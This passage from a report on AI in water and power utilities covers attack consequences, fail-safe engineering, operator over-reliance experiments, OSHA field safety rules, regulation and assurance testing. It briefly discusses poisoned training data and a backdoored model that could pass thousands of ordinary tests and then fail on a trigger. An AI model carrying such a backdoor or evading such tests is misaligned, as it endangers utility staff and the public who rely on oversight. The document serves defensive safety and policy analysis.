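| Predictive maintenance | Missed or premature repairs | Lowest | Low |
| Checking models against a shared data store | The utility accepts a faulty model | Moderate | No rating |
| Finding faults on lines | Crews go to the wrong place and restoration takes longer | Moderate to high | High |
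| Autonomous grid control | Part of the grid disconnects or reconnects when it shouldn't | Highest | Moderate |

Fault-finding has a fairly high risk rating both with AI and without it, so the best choice may be to use AI and protect it well. Autonomous control has the most serious consequences if it goes wrong, but only moderate ones if a utility does without it. This supports having AI give advice before it is given control of breakers, although, according to the paper, human-only control will probably become less adequate as grids grow more complex.

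The rankings are expert judgements about the consequences of an attack, not its likelihood. Stewart and colleagues also warn that the same use could rank higher or lower at another utility, depending on how that utility connects the model to equipment. The low rank for maintenance seems reasonable for the grid as a whole, since one missed repair is unlikely to black out a region, but it may be too low given the risk to maintenance staff.

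Like CISA, they recommend a fallback to conventional or manual control, and they would also trigger it when the model's reported confidence is low. They also say that no AI agent should be solely responsible for a critical function. These fallbacks would help with many faults, but a corrupted model can give a plausible wrong answer with high confidence. In that case, the limits on the equipment matter more than the model's own warning signs.

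### Designing out the worst outcome

Cyber-informed engineering, which Idaho National Laboratory and the US Department of Energy promote, starts from those limits. Engineers first identify an outcome that the utility can't accept, such as a poisonous dose of chlorine. They then assume that the software could issue the worst possible command, and change the design so that the outcome can't happen or would be much less severe. The best time to do this is before the plant is built, when a smaller pump or a different pipe costs little.

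The chlorine example could have several such limits. A 400-gram-an-hour pump caps how fast chemical can enter the water, and a flow interlock that doesn't depend on the PLC limits dosing when flow drops at night. The pump could also draw from a small tank that staff refill by hand once a day. A tank holding 6 kilograms would cover the 4.8 kilograms used in a normal day, but at the pump's maximum rate it would be empty after 15 hours, which limits how long an overdose could last.

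For the water tank, engineers could likewise set the hard-wired float switch high enough to give a crew time to arrive if the pumps don't start, and add an overflow pipe in case they don't stop. On the grid, a utility might block a learned controller from operating breakers whose opening would overload another line, or require a separate device to approve the operation. Engineers can design these measures without knowing which model the utility uses or how an attacker might fool it.

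The approach has drawbacks. If muddy river water needed 5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the small dosing pump could treat only 80 m³ an hour instead of 100. A larger reserve in the tank leaves less room to save money by pumping at night, and water that sits too long loses its chlorine. Older plants may have to replace working equipment to get the same protection.

It also works better against some dangers than others. A pump that is too small to deliver a poisonous dose stays too small even if an attacker controls every computer in the plant. No single device can similarly protect a region that has too few power stations running because its demand forecast was wrong. The nearest equivalent is a reserve large enough to cover the forecast error and a power station failure at the same time, and the utility has to pay for that reserve every day.

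## Whether operators and maintenance crews would notice in time

A relief valve or a float switch protects people even if nobody is paying attention. Many dangers in a utility have no such device, so someone has to notice an error before it causes harm. The agencies' advice to keep a person involved in critical decisions also depends on that person being able to spot a bad one.

In experiments, control-room staff often notice something is wrong, but they seldom suspect an attack, and some people accept bad advice even after checking it. Field crews have a better defence, because safety rules require them to test a line, pump or tank themselves, whatever the screen shows. That defence depends on crews following the rules, and it is weakest for equipment that looks sound until it fails.

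### Accepting wrong advice

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied over-reliance experimentally in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system, a task designed to resemble control-room work. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, the students had to find the cause, order the right repair and keep the system steady by hand in the meantime.

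One group of 14 students worked without help, and the other three had software that diagnosed each fault. The software gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. The researchers had warned the students that it could make mistakes and told them to check every diagnosis.

| Help from the software | Students who got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (43%) |
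| Diagnosis and a list of actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, and actions carried out once the student agreed | 5 of 14 (36%) |

The software was useful the rest of the time. Students using it diagnosed almost every ordinary fault correctly, while those working alone diagnosed 91% correctly.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on those readings than usual, while students who caught the error slowed down. In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation at this point and asked students what they had seen. Four of the five who had accepted the wrong diagnosis after opening all the necessary readings couldn't recall them correctly. A utility that requires operators to open a second sensor's reading before approving advice could therefore have a complete record of checks and still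 miss an error.

The second experiment also suggests a fairly cheap remedy. Of the 44 students who had never seen the software fail, 9 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had already seen one failure. A utility could give operators deliberately wrong advice in a training simulator so that they don't first encounter it during an attack.

It is less clear how experienced operators would do. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. More automation improved the crews' awareness of the situation and did not make them worse at handling failures. But Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the failure in this experiment was a valve that wouldn't close, while the software helping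 the crews kept working. The result therefore doesn't show how the crews would have responded to wrong advice. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect.

Removing the AI's advice would also have drawbacks. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested an AI adviser with 47 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant and found that it lowered their perceived workload and improved their awareness. They also cite a nuclear study with 32 graduate students in which a support system cut errors by 25%.

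Grid operators have little experience with advice from AI. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI advisers in a grid control room. GridOptions offers several plans for preventing overloaded lines and leaves the choice to the operator. Comparing plans might keep operators more alert than approving a single one, but it wouldn't help if every plan relied on the same false reading.

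### Loss of manual skill

For the last 40 minutes of the first experiment, all the students worked without the software again. Those whose software had carried out the repairs were slightly worse at keeping oxygen within its limits than at the start. The other students who had received help were better than at the start, probably because of practice. None of the groups became worse at diagnosing faults.

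This is weak evidence of lost skill, but the students had used the software for only two hours. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects normally develop over months or years, so their experiment may understate them. CIGRE is also concerned that, with less human oversight, staff may lose their understanding of how the AI's decisions affect operations.

A pump scheduler that acts on its own saves a utility more work than one that only advises, but it probably also gives operators less practice at the job they would have to take over.

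### Too many alarms

Operators can also miss a warning because too many others arrive with it. In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, 25 pipeline and refinery operators ran a simulated liquid pipeline for an hour at a time, with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes what appears to be the same research and reports that professionals took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. They began to fall behind at 30 alarms per ten minutes.

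An operator who spends 26 seconds on each alarm can deal with about 23 in ten minutes. If 30 arrive in that time, seven are left waiting. After an hour at that rate, about 42 alarms would be waiting, and an operator who took them in order would need 18 minutes to reach the newest one, during which a dosing pump could deliver a lot of chlorine.

Control Design's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that in earlier tests, which lasted only ten minutes, operators' performance was steady up to ten alarms and a queue began to form at 20. A related study, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, recommends no more than one alarm a minute and a display that groups alarms by category.

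Real plants can have far higher alarm rates than that. Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* describes hundreds of alarms per ten minutes, lasting for hours, as common. An attack that disturbed many pumps at once might set off a similar number, and the most important one could be far down the list. AI that groups alarms could help with this, but not with alarms that attackers have disabled, as they did in 2026.

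### When the screen shows normal readings

A few small experiments have tested whether operators notice false readings. In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (2019), Adams, Murchison and Bruneau put a two-person crew in a nuclear simulator and made valves open or stick so that the reactor lost cooling water. In four of the six main scenarios, some displays falsely showed normal conditions.

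The reactor core had enough cooling in every scenario. The operators noticed that some readings didn't fit their own actions, and once joked that it could be a cyberattack. They told the researchers that their job was to follow the procedures until the plant was stable, and that finding the cause came later. Automatic safety systems also acted during the scenarios, so the operators weren't solely responsible for keeping the core cooled. The study tested only one crew, so it can't show how often others would succeed.

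The crew of a nuclear plant may not need to recognise an attack, because procedures and automatic protection can bring the plant to a safe state whatever the cause. A small waterworks may have neither a written procedure for the situation nor a separate safety system, so it depends more on someone working out what has happened.

Other simulator studies suggest that recognising an attack takes time. *Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot study in which an attack script froze pressure readings to hide a rise in pressure. The operator knew how the reactor normally behaved and realised that something was wrong, but didn't suspect an attack. Once told of a possible attack, the operator also began to doubt other readings.

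*The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) describes a study in which eight nuclear operators each worked through four ambiguous faults and received a warning about a possible cyberattack before the last two. Three operators raised the possibility of an attack, and only after the warning. In separate interviews, nuclear crews said they would investigate any abnormal reading but would first assume a technical failure.

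Staff who assume that a malfunction is an equipment fault are usually right, since equipment breaks far more often than anyone attacks it. But if they replace a sensor that only seemed faulty, they may leave an intruder connected. Grid dispatchers have even less chance to investigate. *Cybersecurity Awareness in the Power Grid* (2016), which draws on interviews and observations, reports that they don't have time to look for signs of an attack during their first response to an incident.

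### The Oldsmar case

The best-known example of an operator noticing in time may not have been an attack. At 8 a.m. on 5 February 2021, someone logged in remotely to the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. This caused no concern because supervisors often used remote access, according to the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021). At 1:30 p.m. an operator reported seeing a second remote user raise the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye), which controls the water's acidity.

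A cyberattack on a Florida water treatment facility changed a setting from 100 to 11,000 parts per million, and the operator changed it back at once. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, said that if the operator had missed the change, acidity alarms would have alerted staff in time to correct it (ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021)).

Two years later, Braithwaite called it a "non-event" and said the employee who reported the change had probably caused it. The FBI told reporters it had found no evidence of a cyberattack, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). The FBI was more cautious in CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*, saying only that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. The sheriff's office said at the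 time that the case was still open.

WaterISAC had suggested early on that the cause could be a typing error. Someone trying to change 100 to 110 would have entered 11,000 if they left the last two zeros of the old number in place.

Either way, the operator could catch the change because the screen showed it accurately while someone was watching. At an unattended plant, or one with a falsified display like those in the 2026 campaign, the acidity alarm would have been the next chance to notice. A limit on the dose setting would have blocked the change whether it came from an intruder or a typing error.

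### Safety rules for field crews

A wrong status on a screen can lead a field worker to touch live equipment or walk into poisonous gas. The main US safety rules come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and they apply whether or not AI produced the status. But federal OSHA doesn't cover employees of towns and counties, which run much of the country's water supply. Roughly half the states, including Minnesota but not Florida, have state plans that extend equivalent rules to these workers.

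The four cases below illustrate how a corrupted model could contribute to an injury. In each, the best protection is a check that doesn't use the model or its data.

### A live line that the screen shows as dead

Suppose a storm damages a power line, and a model works out which sections have lost power. A false reading shows a closed breaker as open, so the model marks the section beyond it as dead. Operators send a crew to repair that section, and a worker who touches the live wire could die.

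Before a crew treats a line as dead, OSHA's standard for electric power work, 1910.269, requires the utility to open and tag every switch that could feed it, and to disable remote and automatic closing where the equipment allows. The crew must then test the line with a voltage detector and, in most cases, earth it by connecting its wires to the ground. The test will show if a line reported as dead is still live. Earthing limits the danger if the line becomes live later, for example because an automatic system reroutes power through it.

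These steps fail if the crew skips the test because the screen shows the line as dead. A detector with a flat battery can also show a live line as dead, so crews should try it on a known live source before and after the test. The steps also fail if the crew tests one line and works on another, or places the earths where they don't protect the person doing the work.

A tag that exists only in SCADA is weak protection, because an intruder who controls SCADA could remove it. A customer's generator can also feed power back into a line even when all the utility's breakers are open. Line workers have died this way, which is a good reason to test every line even without a cyberattack.

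### A pump that starts during repair

Suppose an operator stops a pump from the control room so that a worker can replace a seal. A false reading then makes the tank appear nearly empty, and a closed-loop scheduler starts the pump. The shaft could catch the worker's hand or clothing, or water could burst from the open casing.

Lockout/tagout prevents a pump from starting during maintenance by physically cutting it off from its power. Under OSHA standard 1910.147, the worker has to lock and tag the disconnect switch, release any stored energy such as water pressure, and verify that the pump can't run. Push buttons and other control circuits don't count as isolation, so a stop command from SCADA doesn't either. Standard 1910.269 has similar requirements for power stations.

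A scheduler can't start a pump whose power is locked off, but workers may skip the lock for a five-minute job or lock the wrong switch. Putting the PLC in manual mode isn't enough, because a hard-wired float switch could still start the pump. Water flowing back down the main can also turn the pump, so the worker has to close and secure the valves as well.

A 2019 accident near Odessa, Texas, shows the danger, though it involved no attack or AI. It happened at a station where Aghorn Operating pumped water into an oil field, and the US Chemical Safety Board investigated it. A worker responding to an alarm closed some valves on a pump but didn't lock out its power. The pump started automatically and released water containing hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. The worker died, as did his wife, who had come to look for him. The station's gas alarm wasn't working, and he wasn't wearing his personal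 gas monitor.

### A false gas reading before entry

Fixed gas sensors in a sewage pumping station may send their readings to the same software as the pumps. If a sensor stops reporting, data-cleaning software might fill the gap with the last normal value. An attacker might also freeze the reading. In either case, the screen could show safe air while a worker climbs down into hydrogen sulphide or air with too little oxygen. At a water treatment plant, a similar false reading could send someone into a room with a chlorine leak, which can cause severe lung damage.

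OSHA's confined-space standard, 1910.146, requires a test of the air before anyone enters a dangerous enclosed space. The tester uses a calibrated portable instrument to measure oxygen first, then flammable gases, then poisonous ones. An attendant stays outside to call for help. A personal monitor adds protection if the air changes after the worker goes in.

A common type of personal monitor measures oxygen, flammable gas, carbon monoxide and hydrogen sulphide, but not chlorine, so a worker could walk into a chlorine leak with a functioning monitor and get no warning from it. A chlorine room may not count as a confined space, although OSHA's exposure limit of 1 part per million still applies.

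Gas sensors also lose accuracy and need regular calibration. Some gases collect near the bottom, so a test at the hatch may miss them. Smell is a poor backup for hydrogen sulphide, because high concentrations quickly deaden the sense of smell.

### A maintenance score that hides a failing machine

A crew can test a line for voltage in seconds, but it usually can't tell from the substation gate whether a transformer's insulation is failing. If poisoned maintenance records lead a model to give an overheating transformer a good health score, the utility might postpone the inspection and send a crew to work nearby. If the transformer then fails violently, it could throw burning oil over them. A badly worn breaker with a good score might fail to open during a short circuit, exposing the crew to a dangerous electric arc for longer.

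Inspections that the utility carries out regardless of the score provide an independent check. Technicians can test transformer oil for gases that form when insulation overheats, look for hot spots with a thermal camera, or measure how quickly a breaker opens.

The rules on checking a transformer's insulation are weaker. Standard 1910.269 requires employers to determine the condition of equipment before work starts nearby if that condition affects safety, but it doesn't set a schedule for oil tests. NERC sets maximum intervals for testing protection relays and the circuits that trip breakers, but not for checking insulation.

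Inspections also won't catch a wrong score if the utility uses the score to decide what to inspect, because equipment wrongly scored as healthy won't be inspected. The agencies' generator example had a similar gap, since its targets didn't count missed failures.

Random inspections can easily miss failing transformers that have good scores. If a utility has 200 transformers with good scores and four of them are failing, inspecting 20 at random in a year gives only a 35% chance of finding any of the four. Inspecting every transformer at a fixed interval would find more but cost more. Crews can also stay clear of old equipment while someone switches it remotely, which protects them even when the score is wrong.

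### Injuries on record

There appears to be no public record of an injury caused by a corrupted AI system at a utility. Such a case could be hard to recognise, because investigators might record the cause as contact with a live line without examining the model that had marked the line as dead.

Wrong status information has contributed to deaths elsewhere. At BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, an instrument showed the liquid level in a tower slowly falling while the tower was overfilling. A separate high-level alarm didn't sound. The liquid overflowed and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board.

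The false reading came from a badly calibrated instrument, but an attacker might have shown the operators much the same thing. A mass balance would have revealed the error, because liquid was entering the tower and hardly any was leaving, but the control system didn't show the two flows on the same screen.

### Running by hand after an attack

Once staff stop trusting the screens, they have to run the equipment manually. In Braham, workers restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days. In Plymouth, a larger Minnesota city, attackers compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, and staff switched to manual operation until they resolved the breach. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) describes both incidents.

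Staffing quickly becomes a problem if a repair takes longer. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. In a two-person department like Braham's, each person would work 84 hours a week. The SANS survey on manual operation suggests that larger organisations would struggle too.

Travel adds to the work when sites are far apart. Suppose each of 16 sites needs a visit every two hours, and each visit takes 25 minutes including the drive. One round takes 400 minutes of crew time, so the utility needs four crews on every shift. Sites with large tanks could wait longer, but a sewage pumping station may overflow within hours if nobody starts its pumps.

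Long shifts also make mistakes more likely. At Texas City, some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and investigators thought fatigue had probably affected their decisions. A tired utility worker, alone at the sixth pumping station of the night, might be more likely to skip a gas test or a lock. Restoring the computers is also dangerous, because a repaired PLC may start a pump that someone is still working on. Crews need to keep their locks on until everyone is clear.

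The FBI and EPA recommend that utilities practise manual operation and routinely test their backups and standby systems. They also advise checking a backup for malicious code before restoring it, which could slow recovery in a small town that depends on a contractor for such work.

Exercises can show which parts of a response take time. In one, staff from three Swedish nuclear plants took a couple of hours to disconnect a hijacked PLC and arrange its repair, while water from a simulated coal plant flooded the floor (WINS, *Hacking nuclear systems is the ultimate cyber threat. Are we prepared?*). A study of Norwegian municipalities found that exercises improved procedures and clarified responsibilities (Norwegian SciTech News, *Why municipalities need to conduct more cybersecurity exercises*, 2026). The Norwegian municipality of Østre Toten had to go back to pen, paper and fax overnight after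 a cyberattack.

Those municipal exercises are useful practice in coordination and difficult decisions, but they don't test whether anyone can find and turn the right valve. A water utility could learn more by running a few stations by hand for a whole night with only the staff who would normally be available.

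## Which assurance practices are required, and what would show they work

Whether a utility has to practise manual operation, or test an AI model against false readings, depends on where it is, what it supplies and how big it is. Most binding rules cover cybersecurity in general and don't require tests of AI. The European Union's AI Act covers AI in utilities, but its duties for them start only in December 2027 and will probably exclude many of the forecasting and scheduling models that researchers have attacked.

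There is also little evidence that any of these rules reduce harm. Auditors mostly check whether a utility has done what a rule requires, and they can't learn from that whether its pumps would be safe if the software went wrong.

| Rules | Who they cover | Binding? | Evidence required | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk category | Developers and users of AI safety components in water and electricity supply | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Risk assessment, test results, technical records, logs | Yes |
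| EU NIS2 directive | Mainly medium-sized and large utilities | Yes, through national laws | Security measures, incident reports, audits | Only as a tool for defence |
| NERC's cyber standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Yes | Records, security tests, audits | No specific rules |
| US Safe Drinking Water Act | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Yes | A certificate that the utility has assessed its risks and has an emergency plan | No |
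| Ofgem's AI guidance | British energy companies and their AI suppliers | No | No fixed tests | Yes |

### The EU's high-risk category

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity. The developer must assess the risks, check the training data, test the system, and build in logging and human oversight. It must also take appropriate measures against data poisoning and adversarial inputs. Developers certify their own compliance for these uses, without needing approval from an outside inspector.

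These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A developer that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard, on quality management. Developers still have no official EU standard for showing that a pump controller can withstand false data.

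Older systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a supplier has sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. Utilities often keep equipment for decades, so a private utility could be running an exempt system long after the law takes effect. It is less clear how this exemption applies to a model that the utility retrains every day.

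The amended law defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A system meant only to improve performance or automate a task has no safety function. A pump scheduler sold to cut electricity bills would not meet the first part of the definition, but it might meet the second if a scheduling mistake could drain the tank.

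The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) favour a narrow reading of "high-risk". According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the system must directly protect the infrastructure, and the utility's government must have designated it a "critical entity". A small waterworks without that status could use the same AI as a large one and face none of the high-risk duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

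The Commission has also published draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its AI Act help desk.

| High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|
| An AI pressure sensor in a water network | Demand forecasting for the electricity grid |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Warnings of likely outages sent to grid operators |
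| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Anomaly detection whose results an operator checks |
| Cameras and drones that protect a site's perimeter | Monitoring of grid networks for cyberattacks |

The two kinds of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart because a person makes a decision based on the results in both. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances over 15-minute intervals. It accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability but finds no direct link to harm. In the Swiss simulations, a wrong forecast indirectly cut off customers.

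The Act's preamble narrows the category further. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as protecting infrastructure but "not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, this description covers a sensor that warns of low pressure but might exclude a learned controller that runs the whole plant, because the plant needs the controller to operate.

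The same passage excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. This makes some sense for a network monitor, since missing an intruder doesn't itself open a valve. The exclusion is harder to apply to a detector that monitors tank levels. If the vendor sells it to find dangerous faults as well as attacks, the exclusion would no longer apply, because cybersecurity isn't its only purpose.

### Cybersecurity rules for utilities

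NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires the utilities it covers to manage cyber risks, plan how to keep services running, check their suppliers' security and assess whether their own measures work. They must also warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours. The preamble encourages the use of AI to defend against attacks, but the directive sets no tests for AI that runs equipment. A utility must still include such AI in its risk assessment, because the duties cover all the computer systems it uses to provide its service. Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, and many were late.

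NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are stricter. They require grid companies to control access, record changes to important systems, look for weaknesses and prepare recovery plans. Auditors check the records, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. But the standards mostly leave out local distribution networks, which the GridTroj tests targeted. They also focus on systems whose failure or misuse could affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. Dispatch software clearly qualifies, but a day-ahead demand forecast may not, because a wrong one takes hours to cause a shortage.

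In the Texas RE slides, Dziho rates AI as a moderate risk to the grid and advises companies to fit it into the existing NERC standards. Those standards should work for access and change control, since a model is software that someone can steal or replace. They are less useful against data poisoning, because an auditor could find nothing wrong if a company retrains a model on false records but documents every step correctly.

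The US government has weaker powers over water utilities. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026), in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, write that the EPA lacks clear authority to set broad cybersecurity requirements. It can require risk assessments and emergency plans, and can order a utility to fix a critical flaw in an emergency. But the duty to assess risks doesn't apply to the roughly 45,000 systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer. Braham, with about 1,700 people, has one of these systems.

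In 2023 the EPA issued a memo reinterpreting its existing rules so that states would check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Several states and water associations challenged the memo in court, and the agency withdrew it.

In its 2025 guidance on AI, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, asks companies to match their precautions to the possible harm, make someone responsible for each system and train their staff. The guidance adds no new legal duties and doesn't cover water companies. Binding cyber duties for both sectors come from separate regulations on network security.

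### Technical standards and failure rates

The main voluntary standard for industrial cybersecurity is IEC 62443, which a regulator or customer can make mandatory by writing it into a rule or contract. Engineers who follow it divide a plant into zones, restrict the connections between them and choose a security level for each zone. The levels range from 1, which protects against accidental misuse, to 4, which protects against a skilled attacker with a lot of money and time. The standard also calls for control systems to check their inputs. This check would reject an impossible value but probably not a plausible false reading.

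IEC 61508 covers functional safety, which means whether a protective system works when needed. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits the chance that it will fail when needed.

| Level | Chance of failure must be below | Tests without a failure needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
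| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column isn't part of the standard. It comes from a simple calculation. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below p, testers need to run about 3/p tests without a failure, because a system that fails at rate p would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. A system that works continuously has an hourly limit instead. At SIL 1 the limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so showing by testing alone that a system meets it would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure.

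Engineers normally judge the reliability of a relay or valve from the failure records of thousands of similar parts, which wear out at fairly predictable rates, rather than from very long tests. For software, they follow a strict development process that lets reviewers trace each requirement to the code. Neither method suits a neural network well, because it doesn't wear out and its thousands or millions of learned numbers aren't rules that a reviewer can check one by one.

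Passing many tests is also limited evidence that a model will be reliable in use. The tests have to resemble the conditions the model will meet, and those change with the weather, the customers and the equipment. Retraining produces a new model, so at least some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. ERCOT retrains its battery and large-customer forecasting models daily, which would leave no time to run thousands of realistic trials on each version. Attackers can also choose inputs that the tests didn't include. For example, a model with a hidden backdoor could pass 30,000 ordinary tests and then fail every time the trigger appeared.

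A small demonstration by Dziho shows how far ordinary accuracy figures are from these limits. The model, built for teaching and not to protect equipment, looked for points on a local grid at risk of abnormal voltage. It was about 84% accurate but missed 5 of the 21 points that were at risk. That is a failure rate of 24%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 47%. Even finding all 21 would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 13%, which isn't enough for SIL 1.

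The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A 2024 ISO/IEC technical report, TR 5469, sorts uses of AI by how much they can affect a safety function, and AI methods by how well existing safety standards can deal with them. It contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a document, TS 22440, that would set them. For now, the easiest way to meet a target failure rate is to give the safety function to a conventional device and assume that the AI may fail.

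### NIST's draft guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing two voluntary guides that could help utilities. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out a plan for one of them, a "profile" on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that would adapt NIST's general advice on AI risk to utilities and similar organisations. It is meant to cover predictable behaviour, safe failure, resistance to adversarial inputs and rigorous testing. One example is a plant-monitoring system that detects when conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers verified it. That ability would address one of the main weaknesses of testing a learned model.

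The note is only a plan for the profile. It sets no pass marks, and NIST was still asking utilities and developers what to include.

The other guide, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is further along. A preliminary draft came out in December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. The comments were meant to inform a first full public draft. The guide covers how to secure AI systems, use AI for defence and resist attackers who use AI. It applies to all kinds of organisations, so a water utility would still have to work out how to apply the advice to a pump or a dosing controller.

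### An assurance case for a pump scheduler

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough. It contains a claim, the evidence for it and the remaining doubts. Safety engineers use assurance cases in several industries, and a utility could write one for a pump scheduler without waiting for a law or a NIST profile.

In the earlier tank example, an AI scheduler runs the pumps, and a hard-wired float switch starts them if the volume falls to 400 m³. The main claim is that no scheduler output, however wrong, will run the tank dry, so nobody has to show that the model is accurate.

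| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The switch starts the pumps whatever the PLC does | Staff make the PLC hold the pumps off, let the tank fall and watch the switch start them | The switch could stick after the test, or someone could rewire it during a repair |
| The pumps can refill the tank | A test at the busiest hour of the day | A power cut, burst main or large fire |
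| Staff would notice a false level | Testers add 300 m³ to the reported level and time how long staff take to find the error | Staff who expect a test may look harder than usual |
| A retrained model is no worse than the last one | The new version replays past weeks, including heatwaves and burst mains | The next emergency may be different, and a backdoor might not show |
| A crew can take over | A full night of manual operation with the usual staff | An attack could hit several sites at once |

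The float switch is simple enough to have a meaningful failure rate. If it fails at a steady rate λ per year and staff test it every T years, the average chance that it has failed when the tank needs it is roughly:

λ × T ÷ 2

Suppose one such switch in 50 fails each year, so λ is 0.02. With yearly testing, the chance is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or 1 in 100. Testing monthly would lower it to 1 in 1,200, and testing every five years would raise it to 1 in 20.

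If the scheduler made a mistake that required the switch once every ten years, and the switch was tested yearly, this protection would fail about once in 1,000 years. That figure assumes the mistakes are accidental. An attacker could drain the tank at any time, so the utility should consider the switch's 1 in 100 chance of failing in each attack. The switch also can't help if the pump won't start. If that happened once in 50 attempts, the total chance of failure would be about 3 in 100, mostly because of the pump. The utility would then gain more from a second pump than from a better model.

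The utility should also state in the case what would overturn it. If an electrician found that the switch's signal went through the PLC, the main claim would fail, and the utility should stop closed-loop use until someone rewired the switch to bypass the PLC. The claim covers only the risk of an empty tank, so the utility would need separate arguments about overflow, high pressure and stale water.

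A utility or vendor that writes its own assurance case has an incentive to choose favourable evidence. An outside tester should try to disprove the case, ideally by staging a false reading when staff don't expect one, with a supervisor ready to step in.

### Trials and audits

No published trial appears to have compared harm at utilities that follow these practices with harm at those that don't. The closest evidence is about individual safeguards, such as the changed passwords in Poland, the independent meters in Xia's simulations and the earlier experience of a software failure in Manzey's second experiment.

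In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September had violated basic requirements for risk assessments and emergency plans. The figure measures compliance, so it doesn't show how much safer the systems that complied were.

CISA has said that organisations using its free scanning service typically reduce their exposure by 40% within a year. The scanning may not explain the whole reduction, because organisations that sign up may already be more willing to fix problems. The figure covers only weaknesses visible from the internet, and the scans don't test what happens when a model receives a false reading.

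A trial that counted attacks would have to be very large because attackers targeted only about 0.2% of US water systems in July. If a safeguard cut that risk in half, to 0.1%, researchers would need about 23,500 utilities with the safeguard and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is nearly every community water system in the country.

Researchers could learn more from problems that are common or that they can stage safely. If 20% of utilities had an exposed controller and a programme cut this to 10%, a study with about 200 utilities in each group would be enough to detect the drop. Researchers could also measure how often staff notice a planted false reading, how long they take to notice it, and whether a float switch starts the pump.

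Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky describe a pilot in Texas in which the federal government, the state and private companies find and fix weaknesses in water systems at no cost to the utilities. If the organisers chose at random which utilities to help first, they could test whether the help works by comparing those utilities with the ones still waiting.

### Mandates and money after the summer of 2026

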